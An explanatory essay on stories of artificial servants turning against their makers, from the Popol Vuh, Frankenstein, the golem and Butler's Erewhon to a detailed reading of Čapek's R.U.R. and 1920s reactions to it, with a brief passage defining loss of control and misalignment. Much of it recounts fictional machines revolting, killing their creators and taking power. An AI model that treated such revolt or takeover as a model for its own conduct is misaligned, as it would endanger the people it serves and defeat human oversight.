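# Robots turning against their makers in fiction, from R.U.R. to the present, and public fears of AI

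## What is a robot rebellion story, and what came before R.U.R.?

In a robot rebellion story, artificial beings or machines made to serve people turn against them by revolting, killing or taking control. The word "robot" comes from one such story, *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about factory-made workers who rise up and destroy humanity. Čapek published the play in 1920, and it was first staged in 1921. His Robots, capitalized here to distinguish them from later metal ones, are made of living matter and look like people. Novels, films and television have reused the plot ever since, and it often comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

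The idea of a made thing that harms its owner or maker is older than Čapek's R.U.R. It appears in a Maya creation narrative, in Jewish legend and in several English-language works of the nineteenth century. The cause of the harm differs among these stories.

### Malfunction, revolt and takeover

"The machines turn on us" can describe three different events. A machine can malfunction and hurt somebody without wanting anything, because a part fails or conditions arise that its builders did not plan for. A machine can refuse or revolt, acting on an aim or grievance of its own against the people it serves. And machines can take over, gaining power that people cannot win back. Malfunction and revolt are ways for harm to start, while takeover is an outcome, and a story can have any of them without the others. A single servant may revolt and kill its master but gain no power. Machines may also take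 over without a revolt, if people keep handing them work until they cannot manage without them.

Three terms from current AI research describe related ideas. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a review by more than 100 experts, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, though definitions differ over which outcomes count and how soon they might occur. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its makers did not intend. It doesn't fit neatly under malfunction or revolt, because every part may work as designed and the system need not resent anyone. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Neither loss of control nor existential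 risk implies the other, because a loss of control could be brief and local, and an asteroid could end humanity with no AI involved.

### Revenge for ill treatment

The Popol Vuh is the creation narrative of the Kʼicheʼ Maya of highland Guatemala. People passed its stories on by word of mouth for generations, and an anonymous Kʼicheʼ author wrote them down in Roman letters around 1550, according to Oregon State University's *Mesoamerican Creation Narrative*.

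In one episode the gods try to make beings who can speak, remember their makers and worship them. They carve men from wood and make women from reeds. These people talk and have children, but they have no hearts or minds and forget the gods, so a god named Heart of Sky plans a flood to destroy them. Then their animals and kitchen tools attack them. The dogs and turkeys say they will eat the people who ate them. The grinding stones, which have had maize scraped across their faces from morning to night, promise to grind their owners' flesh. The pots and griddles, black from the fire, burn them. When the wooden people run for the rooftops, the houses collapse, and when they try to hide in caves, the caves close. Spider monkeys are said to be the wooden people's descendants.

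This is much closer to revolt than to malfunction, since the tools speak, list their complaints and repay each injury in kind. But they do not act entirely on their own account, because Heart of Sky has already condemned their owners and the attack is part of the sentence. Nor do the tools rule anything afterwards. The victims are themselves artificial, a failed creation that the gods destroy. The sixteenth-century Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas recorded a related belief that, at a coming judgement by fire, the grinding stones, pots and other things that serve people would turn against them.

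The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) also has a grievance against its maker, who deserted it. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, builds the creature in secret out of ambition and flees in disgust as soon as it lives. The novel is related to the robot rebellion story but isn't one by a strict definition, because Victor didn't make the creature to serve.

The creature is harmless at first. He discovers fire, hides in a hovel beside a poor family's cottage and learns from them what speech is. When he realises that they are going hungry, he stops stealing their food, and at night he cuts their firewood. Other people scream, faint or stone him on sight. By the time he confronts Victor, he has killed Victor's young brother, and he defends himself by asking, "Shall I not then hate them who abhor me?" Victor half accepts this argument, reflecting that a creator owes his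 creature some happiness before complaining of its wickedness.

The creature then demands a female companion. Victor agrees and works on her in a hut in the Orkney Islands, but tears the unfinished body apart. The creature has sworn to live far from people, but Victor fears that his companion "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". He also fears that the two might have children whose descendants could threaten the survival of the human species. Human extinction therefore appears in *Frankenstein*, but only as Victor's fear about beings who never come to exist. The creature takes revenge on Victor by killing his friend and then his bride. No other being in these older stories so clearly has a will of its own. Isaac Asimov later borrowed the title for his "Frankenstein complex", the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers, although in Shelley's plot the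 maker turns on his creation first.

### A servant that grows too strong

The golem of Jewish legend, a silent man of clay whom a rabbi brings to life with Hebrew words, has hardly any will. In *The Golem*, Gelbin (2021) traces the word to Psalm 139, where it means something like a shapeless mass or embryo, and the ritual to medieval Jewish mystics in the German-speaking lands. The mystics wanted to learn how God creates and had no interest in making a servant.

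A letter of 1674 by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, describes a dangerous servant. Arnold reported that Jews made golems to do their housework. The Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead keeps the golem alive, and it grows a little every day. When its makers begin to fear its strength, they rub out the first letter, leaving *met*, "dead", and it turns back to clay. A Polish rabbi named Elias waited until he could no longer reach his golem's forehead. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* gives a translation in which he ordered the golem to take off his shoes, wiped away the letter as it bent down, and died under the falling mud.

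That golem kills its maker while carrying out an order, and nothing in Arnold's version suggests anger. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the danger is natural power that grows without restraint. Other tellers softened the ending. In Rabbi Jacob Emden's version, from the early eighteenth century, the golem only slaps its maker.

Most people now connect the golem with Prague and with Rabbi Judah Loew, who died in 1609, but the connection arose long after his death. Leiman (2010), in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, found no mention of a golem in Loew's own writings, in his epitaph or in any Hebrew work of the next two centuries. Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a scholar born in Prague, listed famous golems in a 1780 sermon but did not include Loew's. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the Prague story to a novel that Seligmann Kohn published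 in 1834. Leiman thinks the story probably circulated by word of mouth from the later eighteenth century, so Kohn may have drawn on an older story. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the story of the rabbi of Chełm, Arnold's Elias, stayed just as popular as the Prague story until about 1900.

The story of the golem who defends the Jews of Prague is more recent still. Yudl Rosenberg, a rabbi in Warsaw, published that version in 1909 and passed it off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. Leiman calls the book a literary hoax in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (2002). Its plot includes a Cardinal Johann Sylvester, who never held office in Prague, and it puts Rudolf II on the throne in 1573, when Maximilian II still reigned. In earlier tales, according to Leviant's *Golem Revival* (2008), the golem fetched water and chopped wood. Rosenberg gave it the task of protecting Jews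 from the blood libel, the false accusation that they murdered Christians for their blood, and in his version it never kills anybody.

So the murderous golem of popular memory comes neither from Rosenberg nor from a sixteenth-century Prague tradition. Nineteenth-century Prague writers told of a household golem that gets out of hand, and Paul Wegener's 1920 film brought a rampaging one to a large audience. But a golem could stand for more than fear of technology. Gelbin also describes an 1846 Prague tale by the physician Leopold Weisel in which the golem is an automaton and Rabbi Loew, a skilled mechanic, comes to no harm. Jewish reformers in Prague could use the figure to express confidence in reason and technology, while German Romantic authors such as Achim von Arnim had used it to caricature Jews.

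### Machines that inherit the earth

The English writer Samuel Butler shifted the danger from a single creature to machinery in general. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he applied the theory of evolution to engines and watches, four years after Darwin published it.

The argument is that machines have developed, from the lever to the great steamship, far faster than any animal or plant has changed. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. People are also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which will do for machines what intellect did for humanity. On this argument, humans will eventually be the inferior species.

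Butler's machines have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". They will treat people much as people treat horses and dogs, mostly kindly, because they will need somebody to feed and repair them and to build their young. People may even be better off. After several calm paragraphs, Butler abruptly demands "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If readers object that this is impossible, he says, their objection proves that they are already slaves. This reply is clever but weak, since people can depend on a thing without being ruled by it. The letter is also partly a joke, and Butler regrets in it that a courtship between two steam engines still seems a long way off.

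In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalls that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865. The novel, published in 1872, describes an imaginary country that destroyed most of its machines about five hundred years earlier, after a civil war that is said to have halved the population. The narrator translates the treatise that started the war. Its unnamed author worries about how fast machines are changing, not about any machine that already exists. He doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

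He also answers the objection that machines exist only because they are useful and will die out when they stop being so. He argues that people now depend on machines too, and would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make one. In his account, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master" without an uprising. When an engine bursts or stops, he describes it as refusing to work because its human attendants have broken their side of the bargain, which turns an ordinary malfunction into something like a strike. He leaves it vague whether machines really want anything, and defends the vagueness by pointing to a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the light without a brain. The only actual rebellion in *Erewhon* is by humans against machines, which he calls "our rebellion against their infant power".

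### A broken machine or an angry one

The American writer Ambrose Bierce built his short story *Moxon's Master* (1899) around the doubt over whether a machine has malfunctioned or revolted. Moxon, an inventor, tells the narrator that all matter is alive and that a machine absorbs some of its maker's intelligence and purpose. After a thump from the workshop, Moxon goes in and returns with four bloody scratches on his cheek, explaining that a machine has lost its temper. Later that night the narrator finds him playing chess against a squat figure in a red fez, which shrugs and bangs the table as if irritated. When Moxon calls checkmate, the figure lunges across the board and strangles him.

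Just before the attack, the narrator hears a whirring of wheels, as if a controlling part had slipped and left the mechanism to run free. That would make the death an accident, but the automaton's shrug and its blow on the table suggest that it was angry about losing. In a flash of white light, the narrator then sees its painted face, which looks as calm as a player thinking over a move. He wakes in hospital three days later, and Moxon's assistant tells him that the house burned down, perhaps after a lightning strike. Many years afterwards, the narrator is less sure of what he saw.

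Bierce's first readers could well have also considered that a man was hidden inside Moxon's machine. Nineteenth-century audiences knew of the Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that was a fraud. According to Library of America (2018), a human master hid behind sliding panels, followed the game by means of magnetic pieces and moved the wooden arm with a linkage. Moxon's opponent sits on what seems to be a box, with its legs out of sight, and the story never rules out a man inside.

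The Library of America considers Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" almost certainly the first story to suggest that an artificial intelligence could become sinister. That seems too generous if *Erewhon*, which warns about the moral sense of machines, counts. Bierce added a killing at close range by one particular machine, whose motive the reader has to guess.

### What Čapek put together

Much of the plot of *R.U.R.* had therefore already appeared, spread across earlier works. In the Popol Vuh, servants attack together and a people perishes, but a god arranges it. Victor Frankenstein imagines a new species replacing his own and destroys its first female before she comes to life. Butler writes of vast numbers of machines and an end to human supremacy, but not of a machine uprising. The golem and the chess player are each a single object made by one man. Unlike any of these works, *R.U.R.*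 combines a company that mass-produces artificial workers, an organised revolt by those workers and the end of humanity.

In an interview that Gelbin quotes, Čapek said, "The Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production." A rabbi who was quick enough could stop a single golem by rubbing a letter off its forehead, but nobody could do that to all the robots a factory produces.

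## What happens in R.U.R., and why do its robots rebel?

Čapek first thought of calling his factory-made workers *laboři*, from the Latin word for labour. His brother Josef told him that "robot" was simpler, according to an anecdote in Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Serfdom officially ended in Bohemia only in 1848, so some Czech families could still remember it in 1921. "Rossum" sounds like *rozum*, Czech for "reason", so *Rossum's Universal Robots* means something like "Reason's all-purpose serfs".

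An amateur company in Hradec Králové gave the first performance of R.U.R. on 2 January 1921. It had ignored instructions to wait for the National Theatre in Prague, and had to pay a heavy fine.

### What a Robot is made of

In the opening scene, Harry Domin, the factory's general manager, tells a visitor how the Robots, which are made of living matter, were invented. Old Rossum, a physiologist, went to a distant island in 1920 to study sea animals. In 1932 he found a substance that behaved like living matter but had a different chemistry. He wanted to prove that God was unnecessary by making real people, but after ten years he had made only a man who lived for three days. Then young Rossum, an engineer, decided that a human being was too complicated. He reasoned that a worker who weaves or counts doesn't need to feel happy or play the piano, so he left out whatever did not help with the work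 and, in Domin's words, "rejected man and made the Robot".

The factory mixes the paste for a thousand Robots at once. It has vats for livers and brains, and a mill that spins nerves and veins. A Robot is strong and clever but wants nothing, and even the best ones wear out after about twenty years. In the Czech text, Domin adds that the factory assembles Robots like cars and that they must then learn to speak, write and count. He says they would do quite well as university teachers, because they could recite a twenty-volume encyclopaedia in order but will never think of anything new.

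That joke is missing from Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the version that English-speaking audiences of the 1920s knew. Paul Selver translated it and Nigel Playfair adapted it for the stage. Playfair cut about sixty lines, greatly shortened the last act and removed a Robot named Damon, giving his lines to another Robot, Radius. Čapek's *RUR* (1994), a modern Czech edition, has many other passages that the 1923 English lacks. Playfair may not be responsible for all the differences, because Čapek revised the play in 1921, and Selver seems to have worked from the first edition of 1920 or a manuscript close to it.

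Claudia Novack-Jones's complete translation, printed in a 1990 collection of Čapek's work, follows the revised text. Štěpán Šimek's translation follows the 1920 edition and appears in an MIT Press book reviewed in *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024). Differences between the two translations can therefore come from the Czech texts as well as from the translators.

### Domin's promise

Čapek called the first act a comedy, and much of it is comic. Domin is dictating letters about orders for thousands of Robots when Helena Glory, the daughter of a president, arrives at the factory. She takes his typist, Sulla, for a woman and refuses to believe otherwise, so Domin offers to have Sulla cut open. Sulla doesn't object. To her, death means only that she would "cease to move". Helena then meets the company's directors, takes them for Robots, and asks how they can put up with such treatment.

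She has come on behalf of the Humanity League, which has more than 200,000 members and wants to free the Robots. The directors are amused, and explain that wages would be no use to a Robot because there is nothing it would like to buy. They are much more interested in prices. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, so any factory that doesn't buy Robots will go out of business.

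Alquist, the company's builder, points out that every worker in the world will lose his job. Domin agrees and says that this is the goal. Within ten years, he says, the Robots will produce so much that goods will have practically no price. "All work will be done by living machines", poverty will disappear, and people will live only to perfect themselves. In Čapek's Czech, he also concedes that terrible things may happen first and that nobody can prevent them. The 1923 English version omits that line, which makes him more naive and less ruthless. Domin then proposes to Helena, giving her five minutes to accept, and she does.

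### Ten years later

The second act takes place on the tenth anniversary of Helena's arrival. The directors bring her pearls, a cameo and a new variety of cyclamen, and Domin gives her an armed ship. No letters or telegrams have reached the island for a week.

The audience learns what has happened to the world from old newspapers and Helena's conversation with Domin. Workers rose against the Robots and smashed them, and people gave the Robots guns to put down the uprising. Governments then turned the Robots into soldiers, and many wars followed. Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in one occupied territory, and Robots in the French port of Le Havre have founded their own organisation. According to another report, no human births were recorded anywhere during the past week.

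Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, tells Helena that people have become superfluous, and that nature almost seems to have taken offence at the making of Robots. In the 1923 English version, he also explains that production continues because governments want bigger armies, manufacturers keep ordering Robots, and shareholders won't hear of the limits that universities petition for. He says anyone who called for a complete stop would be stoned, because "it's more convenient to get your work done by the Robots".

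Acting on her own, Helena burns old Rossum's manuscript in her drawing-room fireplace. It is the only record of how to make Robots, and she does not know that the directors are counting on it. Domin has planned to escape by sea with the manuscript and wait until the Robots, unable to make more of themselves, have to accept his terms. To prevent another revolt, he plans for each country to build "National Robots" of its own colour and language, and for people to teach them to hate Robots from other factories.

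Then the mail boat arrives exactly on time, which the directors take as proof that order has returned. It carries only leaflets. One passage reads, "Robots throughout the world, we command you to kill all mankind", followed by instructions to save the factories and return to work.

### The siege and the last man

By the third act, thousands of Robots stand silently around the house. The directors electrify the garden railing and vote to trade the manuscript for their lives, but Helena has to tell them that it has been burned. Busman, the business manager, goes out with half a billion in banknotes to buy off the Robots and dies on the electrified railing. The Robots capture the power station, break into the house, and kill everyone except Alquist. Radius, their leader, spares him because "He works with his hands like the Robots."

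The last act takes place a year later. The Robots have mined a billion tons of coal and filled the world with goods that nobody needs. Eight million of them have died that year, and within twenty years none will be left. They beg Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he is a builder and can't. They offer him living Robots to dissect. In the 1923 text, Radius goes into the dissecting room, but Alquist loses his nerve. In the complete text, Damon demands the experiments and Alquist cuts him open, as Shmoop's *RUR Technology and Modernization Quotes* notes.

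Alquist falls asleep, and the laughter of two young Robots, Primus and Helena, wakes him. Gall made the Robot Helena to resemble Helena Glory and named her after her. Alquist tests the two Robots by threatening to dissect one and then the other, and each offers to die in the other's place. He lets them go, calling them Adam and Eve.

The 1923 English version ends there, without most of the speech that Alquist gives in Czech. In June 1923, Čapek sent the missing lines to Edward Marsh, an English patron of the arts, and complained that the English version had suppressed them. He thought the ending showed faith that humanity would go on in another form. Neither Robot says in the 1923 text that they can have children, so audiences had to assume it.

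### Pain as a safety feature

Trapped in the house, the directors argue about whose fault the revolt is. They give several answers, and the Robots give another after they win.

A possible cause of the rebellion appears in the first act, where Gall is developing pain nerves for the Robots. A Robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine and break a finger. "We must introduce suffering", Gall says, purely to protect the product from damage. When Helena asks whether pain will make the Robots happier, he says they will be less happy but technically more perfect.

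The play gives little support to the explanation in Engelsberg Ideas that the Robots revolt because, once they can suffer, they gradually realise that people are exploiting them. Nobody mentions the pain nerves during the siege. Radius, who smashes statues and refuses to work, never says that anybody has hurt him. In the Czech, and in a fuller English version that Jordan quotes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Helena asks him whether someone has upset or harmed him, and he only complains that she talks too much. He objects to taking orders from people who are less capable than he is.

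The Robots also show defiance before Gall has finished the nerves that will let them feel pain. Hallemeier, who trains them, describes a fit called "Robot's Cramp", in which a Robot suddenly throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, describes the cramp as an unintended result of adding pain, but in the play the cramp comes first. Domin calls it a flaw in the works, while Helena is sure that it is the soul. Bierce left the same doubt about the chess player that killed Moxon. Nobody in Čapek's factory needs to settle the question, because a Robot with cramp goes straight to the stamping mill to be destroyed.

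The ability to feel pain may have made the Robots fear death. In the first act, a Robot named Marius says he isn't afraid of death. Ten years later, Radius jumps violently when Gall pricks him with a needle, and trembles when Gall describes the stamping mill. This evidence is uncertain because Gall has also altered Radius in other ways.

### Helena's wish

Gall confesses to those alterations during the siege. For three years he has been secretly changing how some of the Robots are made, chiefly their "irritability". He says, "I was transforming them into human beings", and he believes this explains everything: the Robots know they are superior, and they hate people. Helena interrupts to say that she asked him to give the Robots souls because she thought that "if they were more like us they would understand us better", but Domin replies that "nobody can hate man more than man".

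Busman then asks how many Robots Gall changed. The answer is a few hundred, about one in a million, so Busman concludes that the changes make no difference.

Gall's theory that the revolt began with the few hundred Robots he made more irritable can't be dismissed because they were so few, since a revolt needs only a few leaders. Radius, who leads the attack on the house, is one of Gall's Robots, and Helena has by then saved him twice, first from the stamping mill and then from a bullet. The Czech text gives the theory more support than Playfair's English version. In the Czech, Gall mentions that the company sold his best Robot, Damon, to Le Havre, the port where the first Robot organisation appears. Playfair removed Damon, so the English version lacks this clue. Even so, the theory explains who started the revolt much better than it explains why all the other Robots joined in.

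### Weapons, orders and numbers

Gall also blames the governments of Europe. "It was a crime to make soldiers of them," he says, and Alquist answers that it was a crime to make Robots at all. Arming the Robots made the revolt possible. The directors face trained marksmen who have also seized a warship.

Military service gave the Robots guns, and it also had them killing whole populations on human orders. The newspaper reports that the Robots who killed 700,000 civilians were "evidently" obeying their commander. In Čapek's Czech text, Helena reads this aloud and tells her nurse that people had ordered them to do it, a remark that the 1923 English version omits. The leaflet's command to spare neither men nor women extends the killing to everybody. But the Robot soldiers were still obeying people, so military service alone doesn't explain why the Robots began giving orders themselves.

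Busman's explanation is the least dramatic: the company made so many Robots that they were bound to become stronger than people sooner or later. He says it couldn't have made fewer, because "It's the demand that controls the output." Alquist is harsher, saying, "For our own selfish ends, for profit, for progress, we have destroyed mankind." Both accounts explain why people didn't stop making Robots in time, but not what the Robots wanted.

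### "Read history"

In the last act, Alquist asks the Robots why they destroyed humanity. One says that they had to become the masters. Radius adds, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history."

In the complete text the speaker is Damon, according to Shmoop's *RUR Power Quotes*, and he says more bluntly, "You have to kill and rule if you want to be like people." Just before this, another Robot says, "We wanted to become people", according to an Engineers Ireland article by Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield. At that point the 1923 English version includes only the wish for mastery, not the plain statement that the Robots wanted to be human.

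Giving the line to Radius in the 1923 version makes him seem to have learned domination from the books Helena gave him. She had put him in the factory library so that he could read everything and show the world that Robots were the equals of people. This connection is partly an accident of cutting Damon. The Czech text makes a different one. In the first act, Hallemeier includes history in his list of what Robots lack, and by the end they have read human history and acted on it. The English list omits history.

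The victorious Robots are justifying themselves after the fact, so their explanations should be treated with caution. Those explanations also vary. In the fuller English version that Jordan quotes, Radius says in his victory speech that people gave the Robots too little life: "We wanted more life." The 1923 acting edition has no such line. Still, history is the best-supported motive, because Radius says the same thing before the revolt, when he has nothing to excuse. When Helena offers to have him put in charge of other Robots, he answers, "I want to be master over people."

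The grinding stones of the Popol Vuh and Frankenstein's creature take revenge for particular injuries. The Robots also have every reason for revenge, but they ask to take their owners' place. Their weapons and numbers make this possible, and Gall's experiment has given them leaders who want it.

### Čapek's own account

On 21 June 1923, George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and Commander Kenworthy debated the play's meaning before a full house at St Martin's Theatre in London, as The Spectator (1923) reported. Čapek replied in the *Saturday Review*. He thought the critics had paid too much attention to one of his devices, and wrote that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

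The men Čapek had in mind included the two Rossums. Jordan quotes his explanation that old Rossum stands for nineteenth-century scientific materialism, with its "foolish and obstinate wish" to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum is a modern scientist who has no interest in metaphysics and wants "not … to prove, but to manufacture". Čapek called the outcome the comedy of science: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." On that account, the revolt begins with two inventors who never ask what their invention will do to other people.

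In private, Čapek described a more political fear. Higbie reports that earlier drafts ended with the Robots' triumph, and that Čapek explained why he changed the ending in a letter to Olga Scheinpflugová, his future wife. He wrote that he had led his dull mechanisms wherever he liked, and he worried that "somebody else may lead the ignorant mass man against the world and God". In the letter, the Robots stand for people who follow a leader without thinking.

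By 1935 Čapek had a different complaint, that stage designers and illustrators had turned his Robots into machines. A 1929 New York production had dressed them in shiny breastplates and riveted helmets. In the newspaper *Lidové noviny* he protested that he had never meant to give the world "plate-metal dummies studded with cogwheels", in the translation quoted by Engelsberg Ideas. The Robots' flesh matters to the plot, because Helena's mistakes in the first act depend on a Robot being able to pass for a person.

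### Do the people become machines?

Several modern readers think the deeper fear in the play is of people turning into machines. Szollosy argues in his Engineers Ireland article that the Robots show what workers do to themselves on an assembly line or in an accounts office, where they give up feeling and desire for efficiency. Jordan goes further and says that humans and robots are essentially the same in Čapek's critique. Drozenová, in *Technika, autonomie a etika*, calls the play a social dystopia rather than science fiction because it deals with what robots do to people, not how the robots work.

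Much in the text supports these readings. Young Rossum defines a man as "something that feels happy, plays the piano, likes going for a walk", and then treats all of it as waste. Fabry, the chief engineer, calls the worker a "human machine" that was "terribly imperfect" and had to go. The directors have become rather mechanical themselves. They talk about nothing but the factory, and Hallemeier calls the timetable "the most perfect product of the human mind" shortly before a boat arrives exactly on time with their death sentence. With the Robots at the gate, Busman keeps adding up the accounts, while Hallemeier asks what enjoyment they ever had.

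Human births end in the play because most people have stopped working, not because their work has become mechanical. Helena says that she burned the manuscript because children had stopped being born, and that this had happened because "human beings were not needed to do the work of the world". Alquist is much angrier in a speech that appears in Čapek's Czech but not in the 1923 English version. He tells Helena that the whole world has become one crazy orgy, in which people no longer even reach for their food, because it goes straight into their mouths to save them getting up. He says that women will not bear children to men who are superfluous, and that nothing is more terrible than giving people paradise on earth.

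Domin hated factory labour, and he says during the siege that he wanted no soul "to be broken by other people's machinery". His Robots freed people from that labour but left them with nothing to do, which is close to the opposite of working on an assembly line. So the fear of becoming a machine fits the factory and its directors well, but not the rest of humanity, who are dying out from idleness before the Robots attack. The Robots spare only Alquist, the one man who still lays bricks, because it calms him.

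The reading also leaves out how the Robots become more like people as the play goes on. Sulla and Marius are harmless because they want nothing, but Radius has acquired pride and a wish to rule, which make him dangerous. Helena had hoped that a more human Robot would be kinder. She was wrong about Radius, but after her death Primus and the second Helena, whom Higbie also counts among Gall's altered Robots, prove her right.

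## What did audiences of the 1920s and 1930s think the robots stood for?

Many of the first American critics of *R.U.R.* thought the Robots stood for factory workers, but they disagreed about whether to dread the Robots' revolt or cheer it on. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the Robots and too little to the human characters. Ten years after those first reviews, "robot" usually meant a metal machine, and the common worry was that it would take people's jobs.

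### From Prague to Tokyo

The National Theatre in Prague opened its production of *R.U.R.* on 25 January 1921, three weeks after an amateur production in Hradec Králové, and kept it in the repertoire until 1927. According to Catalano's *I robot di Karel Čapek* (2020), the play reached Aachen in 1921, New York, Warsaw and Belgrade in 1922, Berlin, Vienna, London and Zurich in 1923, and Paris, Brussels, Stockholm and Tokyo in 1924.

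The Theatre Guild, an avant-garde company, opened R.U.R. in New York on 9 October 1922. It ran for 184 performances, according to the entry *R. U. R* in the Broadway database IBDB. The New York Times estimated at the time that 100 performances probably meant a profit. Within two weeks of the opening, both of Chicago's permanent Czech theatres were also performing the play, apparently without the Guild's help. By the mid-1930s it was a staple of American amateur theatre.

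The play had probably appeared in fewer than the thirty languages by 1923 reported in Radio Prague International's *Karel Čapek's 'robots' at 100*. Higbie searched a library catalogue and found published translations in only seven languages by 1934, including Esperanto. His list omits a 1924 Japanese edition, described in Texas A&M University Libraries' *Robotto*, but it would have to omit more than twenty other languages for the figure of thirty to be right.

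### A working class to be afraid of

Higbie, a labour historian, compared how mainstream critics and labour writers in the United States interpreted *R.U.R.* The play arrived five years after the Russian Revolution, when industrial workers in many countries had been striking in unprecedented numbers. American readers could easily connect the robots with these workers, because the plot summary printed with the English script translated "robot" as "worker".

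John Corbin of The New York Times wrote about R.U.R. twice in its first week. He couldn't decide whether Čapek was more of a socialist or a nihilist. The Robots' language reminded him of "the Russian experiment", yet he thought the play might also please reactionaries, who were pointing to the failures of the Soviet economy. He connected the play with a bestseller of that year, Lothrop Stoddard's *The Revolt Against Civilization*. Stoddard attributed revolutions to the hatred that people he considered inferior felt for their superiors, and blamed charity and social welfare for preserving such people. Corbin agreed that factory work damaged people, but he feared the damaged people themselves, and concluded that civilization's true enemy was "not the machine, but the mechanized human being".

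Robert Allerton Parker, in The Independent, called the Robots an effective symbol of a proletariat that threatened to swamp civilization "by the mere force of numbers". His one complaint was that Čapek's Robots cannot reproduce, since real workers alarmed him by their "sinister multiplication". In The Forum, Roland Holt took the last act as proof of how helpless workers are once they have killed the educated. He wondered what an American playwright could do with the plot if he were to "frankly substitute the Reds for the Robots".

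William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, wrote to The New York Times to blame philanthropists. He argued that employers tell the worker not to think, then build him libraries and community houses that make him want better things. He cited the Russian worker, who had got rid of the intellectuals and was now starving, as proof that "a little knowledge is dangerous". His argument is unkind, but it fits part of the plot fairly well, since the rebel robot Radius was allowed to use a library.

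Readers outside the United States also thought of Russia. According to Catalano, Italians often reduced the play to a satire for or against Bolshevism. In 1923 the journalist Ugo Dadone, who had obtained the Italian translation rights from Čapek, called the play a bloody satire on Bolshevism.

### Rebels to cheer for

Labour writers mostly agreed that the Robots stood for workers, but they saw the rebellion as a sign of the Robots' humanity. Rosa Knuuti reviewed the play in June 1923 for the magazine of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. She enjoyed its satire of employers who would love to manufacture workers without feelings. When she described the killing of all the people on earth, she added, "by 'people' being understood the members of the ruling class".

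Knuuti's reading fits poorly with the play, in which human workers are among the first people to fight the Robots. Corbin and Parker's readings have the same problem, because if the Robots are the working class, it is unclear who the unemployed men attacking them are supposed to be. All these critics focused on one strand of a plot that is also about machines and unemployment.

Labour writers also had criticisms. The reviewer for Labor Age, a union magazine, thought the play worked "as a warning to Capitalism and a symbol of the Russian Revolution" and told readers to go. But the robots win and then die out, and the reviewer was disappointed by the play's answer to how workers could rule once they had won.

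Maida Castellun of The Call, a socialist daily in New York, called R.U.R. "the most brilliant satire on our mechanized civilization". The quotation comes from the Theatre Guild's *Producer's Note* (1923), a selection of press praise, so it may leave out any reservations she had. A writer for the electrical workers' union was still enthusiastic in December 1929, when the play was going on a national tour. The writer found the march on the company's office more exciting than the film comedian Harold Lloyd's capers high above a street, and described the revolt in terms mostly familiar to a trade unionist, saying that the Robots "rebelled, formed a union, took over the world".

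Victor Olander, secretary-treasurer of the Illinois State Federation of Labor, built speeches around the plot of R.U.R. in the late 1920s. He compared old Rossum's manuscript to the knowledge of a skilled trade, which employers were trying to keep as "a secret formula to be hidden from the workers". He also compared the cost of a Robot with the cost of a person. To produce one American worker, he argued, two migrants had to cross the Atlantic, meet, marry and set up a home, then feed and school a child for years before it earned anything. An employer who paid only enough to keep a worker alive was refusing to pay for any of that, and so was treating the worker as a Robot. Olander also criticized unions for neglecting the unskilled workers in automated factories, where he said "a sort of robot" was growing up as a result. He wanted unions to recruit these workers and win a say in how factories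 used machines.

The two camps also differed over the play's romantic ending. Heywood Broun, who admired the play more than most critics did, called the ending "inconsistent and sentimental" in *In the New York Theaters* (1922), while union writers liked it. Higbie suggests that male trade unionists were glad to see children come from families again rather than a factory, because they were campaigning for a wage that would let a man support a wife and children.

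### The people in the seats

Higbie's evidence consists of reviews, readers' letters, union journals, speeches, cartoons, advertisements, photographs and posters. Nearly all of it comes from people who wrote or drew for a living or held office in a union. It is good evidence of which arguments were circulating, but it can't show how many theatregoers shared them or whether machinists in the audience saw themselves in the robots.

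In an NPR interview for Michigan Public's *A play about the revolt of human workers — not machines* (2025), Higbie said that most audiences understood the Robots as human workers who overthrow their masters. That may well be true, but it goes further than his evidence. His closest evidence about an ordinary audience is a report in a Czech-language newspaper in Chicago, which describes people sitting "breathlessly and in almost sepulchral silence" until five past midnight. They were plainly gripped, but we can't tell from their silence whose side they took.

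Some journalists of the time interpreted the Robots differently. In his newspaper review, Broun took the theme to be the relation between people and machinery, and never mentioned Russia. The Robots' final attack impressed him most. Only about a dozen actors came over the balcony against a red sky, but he felt that millions were on the move, and called it "the most terrifying thing we have ever known in the theater". Some of the audience probably felt the same fright without connecting the Robots to the proletariat.

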